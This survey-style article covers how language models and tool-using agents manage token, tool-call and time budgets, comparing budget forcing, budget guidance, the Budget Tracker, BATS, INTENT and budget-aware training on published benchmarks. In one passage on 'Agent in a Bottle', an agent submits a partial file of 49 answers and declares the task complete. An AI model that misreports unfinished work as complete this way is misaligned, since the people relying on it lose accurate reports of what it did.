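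ByteDance's Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model with public weights released on August 20, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), writes its own reminders of how many tokens it has left. In an example from Hugging Face's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*, the model has a 512-token budget and writes partway through its reasoning, "I have used 258 tokens, and there are 254 tokens remaining for use." It later reports 119 remaining, then writes that the budget is exhausted and starts its answer. The model generates these counts itself, so they can be wrong in a way that markers placed by software can't.

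Baseten, which hosts Seed OSS 36B, recommends budgets in multiples of 512 because the model was trained extensively on those values, and advises setting any budget below 512 to 0. An example in vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B* shows that with a budget of 0, the model outputs a note that it has no budget and then answers directly. A model may respond poorly to budgets that never appeared in its training, as with the simulated Hopper and its rescaled clock.

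### Cutting the reasoning off or extending it

Software can also control the length of the reasoning without giving the model a token budget. Muennighoff and colleagues do this with a method they call budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software adds the marker that normally ends it, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model answers based on its reasoning so far. To make the model reason for longer, the software blocks that marker when the model tries to stop and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

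The software always enforces the maximum, so the model never exceeds it. The effect of using "Wait" to extend the reasoning is much less certain. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off after six extensions, and too many could send the model into a repetitive loop.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, repeated these tests with four more models and found that accuracy rose with length mainly because the low scores at short lengths came from cutting the reasoning off. Adding "Wait" usually left the answer unchanged. For one reasoning model, 98.9% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait", and accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues' model sometimes switched back and forth between answers to the same problem, and its score rose after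 the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

Cutting reasoning short does less damage when more of it was unnecessary. Wu found that Muennighoff and colleagues' model could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output, because long reasoning often reaches the answer early and then repeats or checks it. Models that write short solutions began to give fewer correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens less than they needed.

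In *CtrlCoT*, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared cuts with prompting and training on the same short-solution model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the trained version, they collected correct solutions of many lengths to each problem and labelled each solution with its token count. The model then learned to write a solution of the length stated in the prompt. Some of the results on MATH-500 follow.

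| Method | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 71.2% | 575 |
| Shorter length requested in the prompt | 71.0% | 514 |
| Reasoning cut off | 46.0% | 438 |
| Trained, with a loose budget | 68.8% | 429 |
| Trained, with a tight budget | 58.0% | 226 |

At about 430 tokens, the trained model was almost 23 points more accurate than the one that had its reasoning cut off. The prompt preserved accuracy mostly because it hardly changed the length.

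When the token budget is very small, turning a model's reasoning off can work better than cutting it short. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images as well as text. On a broad set of questions with pictures, the model scored 68.9% with reasoning off and 61.6% with reasoning capped at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning became worthwhile somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the score reached 76.0% with 16,000.

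A less abrupt version gives the model a chance to finish on its own. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the software makes a line break or the end-of-reasoning marker more likely once the model has used about 95% of its budget. It forces the ending only if the model reaches the limit.

Forcing a model to finish also requires control over how it generates text. Wu used four of his models through a provider's interface, and adding a hint to the end of their output didn't make them stop. He had to resend the question with new instructions to answer at once, and even that failed with one reasoning model.

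### Steering the reasoning towards an ending

Budget guidance applies gentle pressure throughout the reasoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, trained a small separate network to predict how much reasoning remains. It reads the model's internal activations, which also carried information about remaining length in Merzouk and colleagues' experiments. For every token the model might write next, it estimates the probability that the rest of the reasoning will fit in what is left of the budget. The software then combines the two predictions:

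new probability of a token ∝ model's probability × probability of fitting after that token

Suppose the model is 60% likely to begin a paragraph with "Alternatively" and 40% likely to begin it with "Therefore". The predictor estimates a 20% chance of finishing within budget after "Alternatively" and a 90% chance after "Therefore". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 25% and 75%. With plenty of budget left, both chances of finishing would be close to 100%, so the original probabilities would barely change.

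The software does this only at the start of each paragraph, where the model is most likely to change direction, and it adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model. The language model needs no extra training and never receives the budget, but the whole system is still a time-aware policy because the remaining budget affects which token comes next.

Li and colleagues set budgets of very roughly half the models' usual length and compared guidance with budget forcing at similar average lengths. Guidance was more accurate in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of maths problems. The table shows four of these combinations, with average reasoning tokens in brackets. The first two models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

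| Model and problems | Full reasoning | Budget forcing | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6% (2,598) | 86.0% (1,547) | 88.2% (1,329) |
| R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% (4,446) | 16.7% (2,015) | 33.3% (2,046) |
| R1-32B, AMC | 77.1% (4,156) | 50.6% (1,567) | 69.9% (1,528) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% (13,660) | 43.3% (4,010) | 50.0% (3,981) |

In the last row, the budget was less than a third of the model's usual length, and guidance recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Some problems may need more reasoning than the budget allows, however well the software guides the model.

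These averages don't show how often a single response went over its budget. Guidance makes an overrun less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a developer with a strict limit on each response would still need a forced ending as a backstop.

### When reasoning leaves no room for the answer

A model that writes code needs many tokens for the answer as well as the reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open-weight models a combined limit of 32,000 tokens per programming task. They say a response overflows when the model reaches this limit while still reasoning, and so never writes any code. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the responses overflowed.

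Twist and colleagues found that 94% of these overflows were stuck in a repeating loop, counting only loops of at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no loop. The token count alone doesn't distinguish a looping model, which can be cut off with little loss, from one that is making slow progress and might still reach the right answer. Loops may have been more common here than in ordinary use, because the models always chose their most likely next token.

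Twist and colleagues first tried a prompt that asked for no more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning. It substantially reduced longer reasoning in only one model, Ai2's OLMo3-7B, where the share of responses over 8,000 tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Most others changed much less, and one got worse. A prompt asking for brief consideration of inputs, outputs and edge cases reduced such overflow in Qwen3-8B from 21.4% to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. But this prompt and another asking for concise reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17–19 points, even though that model rarely overflowed. The numerical limit mostly preserved its accuracy.

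They then forced the models to move from reasoning to the answer after a set number of tokens, from 0 to 28,000 in steps of 4,000. Even the largest setting left 4,000 tokens for the code. At each model's best setting, this raised the accuracy of NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B by almost 20 points, and three other models also did better than with unrestricted reasoning. For a small Llama model, the average number of tokens used per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000.

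This differs from the maths results, where cutting reasoning short nearly always lowered accuracy. Without a cut, the model usually finished its reasoning in the maths tests but often gave no answer in the programming tests, so even a rushed programming attempt could improve the score.

### Choosing the number

Twist and colleagues found that no single reasoning budget was best for every model and task. On hard programming problems, the larger models they tested kept improving with more reasoning. On short questions about what a piece of code does, the Qwen models gained most of the benefit in the first few thousand tokens. NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. The researchers chose each model's best setting after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

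Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion from past response lengths. Muennighoff and colleagues tried generating responses repeatedly until one fit a token limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that short responses tend to be the ones where the model took the right approach from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, records in which short responses score best don't show that cutting long ones would help. The method also took 655 attempts on average to get a response that fit within 3,500 tokens.

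*SelfBudgeter* (2025) instead trains the model to set its own token budget. The model first estimates how many tokens it will need, then answers within that number, and its reward depends on both the answer and the length. Like TALE's estimates, this allows a larger budget for a harder question, but SelfBudgeter also trains the model to keep to the budget. The model's choice can't replace a limit set by cost or response time, because a hard question may need more tokens than that limit allows.

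## Does showing a tool-using agent its remaining budget improve results?

In most published comparisons, tool-using agents got better results when they could see their remaining budget. The gains were small in web search and large in coding with a tight cap on tool calls. Seeing the budget may not explain these gains by itself, because most of the experiments also added advice or prices. The most carefully controlled experiment so far found that telling coding agents about their cap made their results slightly worse.

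### The Budget Tracker

The counter that Liu and colleagues tested on BrowseComp is part of a component they call the Budget Tracker. The counter came with advice for four budget levels.

| Budget left | Searches per turn | Pages per turn | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2 or 3 refined queries | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
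| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10% | One search or page in total, only if essential | (same) | Answer, or reply "None" |

They tested the tracker with three models from 2025 on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions in Chinese) and HLE-Search (200 questions that require searching, taken from a very hard general exam). The table gives average scores over three runs, without and with the tracker, again with limits of 100 searches and 100 pages.

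| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

All nine scores rose, by 1.9 points on average, but it is hard to tell whether the budget numbers or the accompanying advice caused the gain. With a budget of 100 searches, an agent stays at the top level, where the advice is to search broadly, until it has used more than 30. Gemini-2.5-Pro used only 14 on average without the tracker, so unless the tracker more than doubled that, the agent mostly received the same advice. A fixed instruction to search broadly, with no numbers, might have worked as well.

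### How much of the gain could be chance?

If each version of the Gemini-2.5-Pro agent answered BrowseComp's 1,266 questions once, the 2-point gain from 12.6% to 14.6% is about 1.5 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The standard error is √(0.126 × 0.874 / 1,266), or 0.93 points, for the 12.6% score and 0.99 points for the 14.6% score. For the difference between two separate samples, it is √(0.93² + 0.99²), or 1.36 points. On the two smaller sets, the standard error is about 4 points, more than any of the gains.

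Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison is fairer than this calculation, which treats the questions as different. A paired comparison counts only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If one version alone solved b of the n questions and the other alone solved c, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. A 2-point gain on BrowseComp is a net 25 questions. If the split was 75 to 50, the standard error is 0.88 points and the gain is 2.2 standard errors. If it was 160 to 135, the standard error is 1.36 points, the same as without pairing. The averages that Liu and colleagues report don't determine the split.

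Averaging three runs reduces the error from randomness in the models' output, which can lead an agent to solve a question in one run and miss it in the next. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the run-to-run standard error is about 1 point for Gemini-2.5-Pro's 2-point gain and less than half a point for Claude Sonnet 4's 1.8-point gain. That would make Claude Sonnet 4's result the more convincing of the two, although three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread.

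All nine comparisons went the same way, which is the best evidence that the difference isn't due to chance. If the tracker had no effect on any question, this would happen one time in 512.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. Without the tracker, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 10.5% with a limit of 30 and 12.6% with a limit of 100, while making almost the same number of searches. Liu and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that its accuracy "barely changes" between the two limits, but this 2.1-point difference is slightly larger than the tracker's gain on the same questions.

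### What the tracker costs

Liu and colleagues also report that the tracker cut costs by 31.3% at similar accuracy. They priced tokens at the provider's rates and each search or page visit at a tenth of a cent.

| Gemini-2.5-Pro on BrowseComp | Limit per tool | Score | Searches | Pages | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without the tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
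| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The 31.3% saving comes from comparing the agent with the tracker at a limit of 10 to the plain agent at a limit of 100. Much of it is due to the lower limit, which saves money with or without a tracker. When both agents have a limit of 10, the tracker raises the cost by 31% and the score by 2.5 points. The cost per right answer is nearly the same, at 53 cents with the tracker and 50 cents without.

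A better comparison holds cost equal. A plain agent with a limit somewhere between 10 and 30 would also have cost 6.8 cents, and interpolating linearly between its scores at those two limits gives about 10.4%. The tracker's advantage at equal cost is therefore about 2.4 points, with the same uncertainty as before.

The agent with the tracker spent some of the extra money on reading. With a limit of 10, it opened nearly twice as many pages per question. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it was managing its resources more deliberately. But the advice names a number of pages to open at each level, so the agent may just have been following instructions.

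### Using spare budget and finishing in time

A budget tracker could help an agent by leading it to use budget it would have left unused, or by leading it to use its budget more sparingly and finish before a cap stops it. BrowseComp with a limit of 100 searches can show only the first effect, because Gemini-2.5-Pro never reached that limit without the tracker.

The second effect looks much larger. In a later test, Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the agent solved 36.8% of the problems without the tracker and 55.4% with it. Both versions made about 46 calls and cost about 19 cents per problem. The gain is six standard errors, even without pairing the results by problem. With a cap of 70, the tracker raised the share of problems solved from 63.0% to 70.0%.

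Runs averaged 46 calls under a cap of 50, so many must have reached the cap or come close. A coding agent that gets cut off before submitting its fix may get no credit, so the tracker probably helped by prompting agents to submit in time. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) supports this explanation. It included a count of the commands used in its agent's input because, without one, agents with a limit of 120 commands tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing.

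A counter doesn't always keep an agent from using up its budget. In *CodeClash* (2025), where models compete by improving their own programs, each agent had 30 turns and one dollar per round. After each command, its input listed the turns and dollars used, along with both limits. The agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models frequently used up all their turns.

Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker on 114 customer-service tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated shopper and uses a store's software. With a limit of 10 tool calls, the tracker raised the average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced the number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4, which suggests that the agent economised. With a limit of 50, success rose from 59.0% to 63.2%, although the agent used fewer than 7 calls with or without the tracker. Knowing the remaining budget probably doesn't help an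 agent that is so far from its limit. The other text in the tracker may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, given so few tasks.

Some agents run out of budget while others on the same task stop too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents up to 5 million tokens to build a cheap program that could do a task as well as a language model. Many runs hit the cap. Letting those runs continue improved some results substantially, but the number that fell clearly short of the language model's performance only dropped from 48 to 47 of the 60 runs. Another agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left. A larger budget would not have helped that agent, and a counter showing its remaining budget would have helped only if it had recognised that its work was unfinished.

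### Planning and checking by remaining budget

With the tracker, the agent decides how to use the remaining-budget figure. Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which uses the figure at specific points.

The agent first separates the clues in a question into those that can turn up possible answers, such as a person's profession, and those better suited to checking them. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, records what each one used, and considers the remaining budget when it revises the plan. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against each clue. The model then accepts the answer, continues on the same path, or tries another. It should continue only if enough budget remains to correct the problem. A short summary replaces the record of a failed attempt, so the agent doesn't repeat that attempt.

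After accepting an answer, BATS starts again and keeps going until it has used up one of its budgets. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers. The table shows how Gemini-2.5-Pro's score, with 100 uses of each tool, rises as the parts are added.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| With the Budget Tracker | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.8% |
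| With planning and checking, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| Full BATS, with new attempts until a budget runs out | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

On BrowseComp, the tracker accounts for 2 of the 12 points, planning and checking for about 4, and the repeated attempts for about 6. When Liu and colleagues removed only the checking, the score fell from 18.7% to 15.4%, and when they removed only the planning, it fell to 17.0%. On the Chinese questions, planning mattered more than checking. They did not test an agent that planned and checked without seeing its budget, so these results don't show whether planning and checking depend on seeing it.

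Full BATS is also expensive. It made 87 searches per BrowseComp question and cost about $1.10, roughly 11 times as much as the plain agent. Software can spend a leftover budget without any signal by running the plain agent again and taking the most common answer. Liu and colleagues compared BATS with this method, and BATS did better for the same money. On the Chinese questions, the version that stops at the first accepted answer scored over 37% for about 23 cents, while matching that score with repeated runs of the plain agent cost more than 50 cents. This is good evidence for BATS as a whole, but not for its counter.

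### Letting software act on the budget

If a model uses the number badly, the surrounding software can use it instead. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself and steps in only after a whole attempt. In their method, the agent explores several lines of work as branches of a tree. After each step, the model scores how much progress the step made, because models tend to be overconfident when they rate the overall state of their work. The software then chooses which branch to extend, with a probability proportional to

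V^(1/r)

where V is the branch's value and r is the fraction of the budget left, taken from whichever of the token and tool budgets is lower. Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the better one has a 67% chance of being next. With half left the chance is 80%, and with a quarter left it is 94%. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the money runs out.

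Li and colleagues found that, on four sets of multi-step questions, this method with a small budget did better than independent parallel attempts with four times the budget. The two methods differ in much more than their use of the budget. Comparing this method with the same tree search using a fixed exponent would show what the remaining fraction of the budget contributes.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark that requires calling online services. Each tool was given a random price between 5 and 50 units. The agent had 50 units per task, and a run that overspent counted as a failure. One version of the agent had no information about costs. Another received the prices and a running account of its spending, but could still overspend. In the remaining versions, software enforced the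 budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved | Tokens used | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 1.0× | 18.1% | 1.0× |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 0.6× | 48.5% | 0.8× |
| Software sets a quota of calls for each tool | 46.4% | 0.8× | 57.7% | 0.9× |
| BATS | 53.0% | 4.1× | 52.8% | 5.8× |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 1.7× | 76.0% | 2.4× |

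Cost information helped both models a great deal, mainly by keeping them within the budget. The share of runs that stayed within budget rose from 34.5% to 67.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 24.7% to 87.6% for GPT-5 nano. However, this is a weak test of the remaining-budget signal because the agents without cost information weren't shown tool prices either. Without prices, an agent can't distinguish a 5-unit tool from a 50-unit one, so it is unlikely to stay under 50 units.

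BATS did better than the quotas with one model and worse with the other, while using five to seven times as many tokens. The best method was INTENT, the paper's own method, which estimates how much the rest of the task will cost, as a counter does not. Before each tool call, a smaller trained model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming every call works. The software then divides each price by the predicted chance that the call will succeed, since the agent is likely to retry until it does. A 10-unit call with a 50% chance of success therefore counts as 20 units. If the total is too high for the remaining budget, the software blocks the call and returns the projected plan to the agent, which can look for a cheaper one.

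### When the number is not enough

Some agents don't keep to a budget even when the amount left is in their input. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models $10,000 for web searches across 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $50 each, the budget covered 200 searches, or two for every five questions. One prompt included the price, the total budget, and how many questions had been answered and searches made. Another also included how many searches were left.

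When the prompt stated how many searches were left, most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget. When models had to calculate the remainder themselves, none kept their searching under control, even though the arithmetic is simple. For example, after 60 searches at $50 each, a model with a $10,000 budget has $7,000 left, enough for 140 more. These results suggest that developers should state the remaining amount instead of leaving the agent to calculate it, and should also enforce the limit.

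The models had trouble staying within the budget, and Wu and colleagues found that they were also poor at choosing which questions to use their searches on. Most of them gained slightly less from searching when the prompt mentioned its cost. A model that can search on only two questions out of five needs to know which answers it would otherwise get wrong, and a budget counter doesn't provide that information.

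Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested agents that do receive that kind of information. Their agents had no cap, but each extra step reduced the reward for a right answer. In the simplest task, one of three boxes held a prize. The agent could commit to a guess or open a box to check it, which multiplied the eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to guess when the most likely box has a probability above γ. If γ is 0.6 and one box has a 70% chance, guessing is worth 0.7 on average, while checking first can't earn more than 0.6.

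Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 23% of games when it knew only the cost of checking, and in 94% when it also knew each box's probability. The model could therefore do the calculation when it had the probabilities, which any player would need to follow the policy reliably. With its reasoning turned off, it followed the policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

The benefit was much smaller in more realistic tasks, where the probabilities had to be estimated. When Ding and colleagues gave the model an estimate of its chance of answering a factual question correctly, its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In a coding task where the model had to guess a file's format, estimates based on the file's name raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240.

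More budget may also improve results very little. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, always told their search agents the remaining budget and removed the search tool once it ran out, so their results can't show what the signal adds. They varied the cap, using six models and the same questions for each. Scores generally rose up to about three searches and then flattened. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, GPT-4.1 mini scored 66% with one search, 78% with three and 80% with no search limit. Three of the other models did slightly worse with no limit than with three searches. On questions like these, a signal that led an agent to use its spare searches would mostly increase the cost. Such a signal is more likely to help on BrowseComp, which was designed to need persistent searching.

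### Negative results

*ContextBudget* (2026) reports a direct null result for a different resource, space in the context window, which was limited to between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Adding the remaining budget to the input of an existing search agent, Search-R1, did not improve its answers. Search-R1 had no way to manage its context, so it could do little with the information. The researchers also trained an agent to compress its earlier findings when space ran low. Removing the budget from that agent's input made its performance significantly worse.

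The signal was similarly important in *SeqRoute* (2026), where a small trained program chooses whether a stronger or a weaker language model should handle each request. Removing the remaining budget from the program's inputs raised its use of the expensive model from 39.3% to 58.5%, and the share of cases in which it ran out of money from 24.3% to 34.1%. Both results suggest that a signal is most useful to a policy that has learned to use it, whereas the Budget Tracker relies on how a model already responds to budget information.

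*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the Budget Tracker findings. Its hypothesis, stated in advance, was that coding agents that knew their token cap would solve at least as many problems as agents that didn't, with less waste. The experiment separately varied whether the software enforced a cap and whether the agent knew about it, and used an uninformative sentence as a placebo.

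The cap itself had a large effect, with agents solving 63.0% of problems at the tightest level and 82.4% at the loosest. Announcing the cap did not help. The estimated effects of announcing it were −2.8 and −4.2 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero under the tight cap. The results also ruled out a benefit of 10 points, the size the study was designed to detect. Giving agents a specific target did no better than the placebo sentence.

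This result may differ from the 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified because the two experiments gave agents different budget signals. The Budget Tracker counted tool calls and updated the count after each one. An announced token cap gives the agent less information, since models are poor at counting their own tokens. An agent told its limit but not how much remains may hurry when it doesn't need to. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet compared the two kinds of signal on the same agents under the same cap.

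### An experiment that would isolate the signal

The same crossed design would work for a running counter. Every version of the agent would have the same model, tools and opening instructions, and would get no advice about budget levels. Only the cap and the text after each tool result would differ between versions.

| Text after each tool result | With the cap enforced | With no cap |
|---|---|---|
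| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The true count of calls left | Yes | Not possible |
| A countdown from the same number, with nothing behind it | Not applicable | Yes |
| A placebo of the same length that doesn't mention a budget | Yes | Yes |
| A false count in the same format | Yes | Not applicable |

Comparing the true count with the placebo under an enforced cap would show the effect of the budget information. Comparing the placebo with no added text would show how much any regular interruption helps, perhaps because it prompts the agent to review its progress. Without a cap, the agent is never cut off, so a countdown could change the results only by changing how the agent works.

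The false count tests whether the agent uses the number. An agent with 50 calls might see a countdown from 30 in some runs and from 100 in others. If it finishes early in the first case and runs out of calls in the second, it is following the count. If it behaves the same way in both, the benefit of a true count must come from something else in the text. The researchers could then test the Budget Tracker's advice by repeating the experiment with the advice added to every version.

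Researchers should compare the versions at equal cost, because a signal that makes an agent spend more may raise its score for that reason alone. A signal that makes the agent give up early will save money, as early stopping did in the tests by Lin and colleagues, but may lose some successes. By running each version under several caps, researchers could plot its score against average spending and compare the versions' scores at the same spending.

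The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect. To detect a gain from 12.6% to 14.6% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 4,600 questions per version if each version had its own questions. If all versions answered the same questions and any two had different outcomes on a tenth of them, about 1,900 would be enough, which is still more than BrowseComp contains. A gain as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would be detectable with about 110 problems per version, even with separate problems for each version, so coding tasks under a tight cap would be the easiest place to start.

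## How are agents trained to use the time they are given?

Researchers train agents to use a budget by varying it between episodes, including it in the agent's input, and rewarding only work that finishes within it. Agents trained this way finish on time more often and adapt their approach to the budget, even when it is somewhat outside the range they were trained on. The outcome also depends on how training treats runs that hit the limit.

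### What training has to supply

Showing an agent its budget during training has little effect if the reward doesn't depend on it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small Qwen models on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to run errands in simulated apps. The prompt stated the total budget, and the software reported the remaining budget after every step. One version earned a reward of 1 for completing the task, however many steps it took. It got better at the tasks but used about the same number of steps whatever budget the prompt stated. Agents that lost reward for going over budget generally used more steps when the budget was larger, and most finished within budget more often.

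An AppWorld step is one block of code, which can contain several calls to the apps. Three of the agents with budget-dependent rewards made more calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The agent with the plain reward made about one call per step under every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. Lamb and colleagues did not train an agent without the counter or the advice, so the experiment shows the effect of the reward but not of the signal.

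The budgets also have to be tight enough that the agent would otherwise exceed some of them, or no run would lose reward for going over. Lamb and colleagues measured how much the agent with the plain reward used, then chose six budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of that usage. For the larger model, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps.

The training method is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts a task eight times, and the update makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. All eight attempts have the same budget, because otherwise an attempt could score above average just by having more steps.

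### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Suppose every training episode has a limit of 150 turns, and a counter shows how many are left. The agent then sees "30 left" only after 120 turns of work. It could learn to finish when the counter reaches 30, or when its context contains about 120 turns, and both rules would earn the same reward. Under a limit of 50 turns, an agent using the second rule would still be working when the turns ran out. An agent using the first rule would wrap up after 20 turns, which may be too early. Training never included a case with 20 turns used and 30 left, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do in that situation.

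*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with a counter under a fixed limit of 150 turns. After reinforcement learning, most of its runs took 120–140 turns, whereas the earlier version tended to submit sooner. It solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems, up from 57.8%, so the extra turns may have helped. It also did better than the earlier version under lower limits, so the improvement did not depend entirely on having 150 turns. But without a version trained on varied limits for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the agent was following the counter or had just learned to work for longer.

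*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with limits of one to five searches. On Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions, the agent scored about 38% with three searches and 42% with eight. Search-R1, which was trained without varying the limit, scored 34% with three and levelled off at around 37%. The two agents were also trained with different rewards, so the varied limits may not explain the whole gap.

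Sun and colleagues lowered the limit step by step from five to one in the first phase of training. In the second phase they drew limits at random, favouring those where the agent's accuracy lagged. Drawing all limits with equal probability left the agent weaker under tight limits, while drawing only those where its accuracy lagged made it worse under generous limits.

They also removed the running counter after the first phase of training, so the agent was told only its total budget. This agent did no better when tested with the counter restored, whereas an agent trained with the counter throughout did noticeably worse when tested without it. An agent can keep track of a handful of searches without a counter, but it can't keep track of seconds that way.

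### Training with a clock

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained an agent to work within a limit in seconds. A token budget is a poor substitute, because the total time includes the delay from tools:

total time = sum over all turns of (generation time + tool time)

Suppose an agent has 500 seconds and takes 2 seconds to generate each turn. If its tools respond instantly, it can take 250 turns. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, it can take only 9 turns and will generate less than a twentieth as much text. The agent should therefore experiment less and plan each call more carefully when its tools are slow.

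The delay can change which model is best. Ma and colleagues had six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, play four text adventure games, which are played by typing commands. With no added delay and a limit of 50–120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest on the game *Detective*. It generated text faster than the two larger models and so made more moves. With about 50 seconds added to each move, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best on every game.

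Their benchmark, Timely-Eval, has three kinds of task.

| Task | What takes the time | Time limits | How the agent learns the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventure games | Generation and simulated tool delay | 30 to 200 average steps | Tool results include the time used |
| Machine learning, such as identifying leaves | Mostly running the agent's code | 1 to 5 average turns | Tool results include the time used |
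| Maths and science questions | Generation | 0.75 to 3 times the time taken with no limit | The agent must call a timer |

Ma and colleagues trained TimelyLM-8B from Qwen3-8B in two stages. The model first imitated a million worked solutions by a much larger model that had a timer and randomly chosen limits. It also imitated the first 50 steps of games played by DeepSeek-V3.2 and a set of data-science examples. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on all three kinds of task.

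The timer ran at different speeds in different episodes, so the model had to check it instead of estimating the time from the length of its own text. This also prepared the model for faster and slower machines.

In the second stage, a run that took t seconds under a limit of Tmax earned

- 0 if t was greater than Tmax
- f if it finished on time but earned no task reward
- f + r + λU(t) if it finished on time with a task reward r above zero

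where f is a small reward for correct formatting and finishing on time, and U(t) = sin((π/2)(t/Tmax)). For maths and science questions, f was 0.1, r was 0.5 for a right answer and λ was 0.4. Under a 48-second limit, a right answer would earn the following.

| Finishing time | U(t) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 24 seconds | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 40 seconds | 0.97 | 0.99 |
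| 48 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 seconds | none | 0 |

### What the clock training achieved

The clearest test used limits of 0.75 times the usual time, which forced the model to work faster than normal. The table gives the share of questions that each version finished on time. (GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
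| After imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with no time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the time reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

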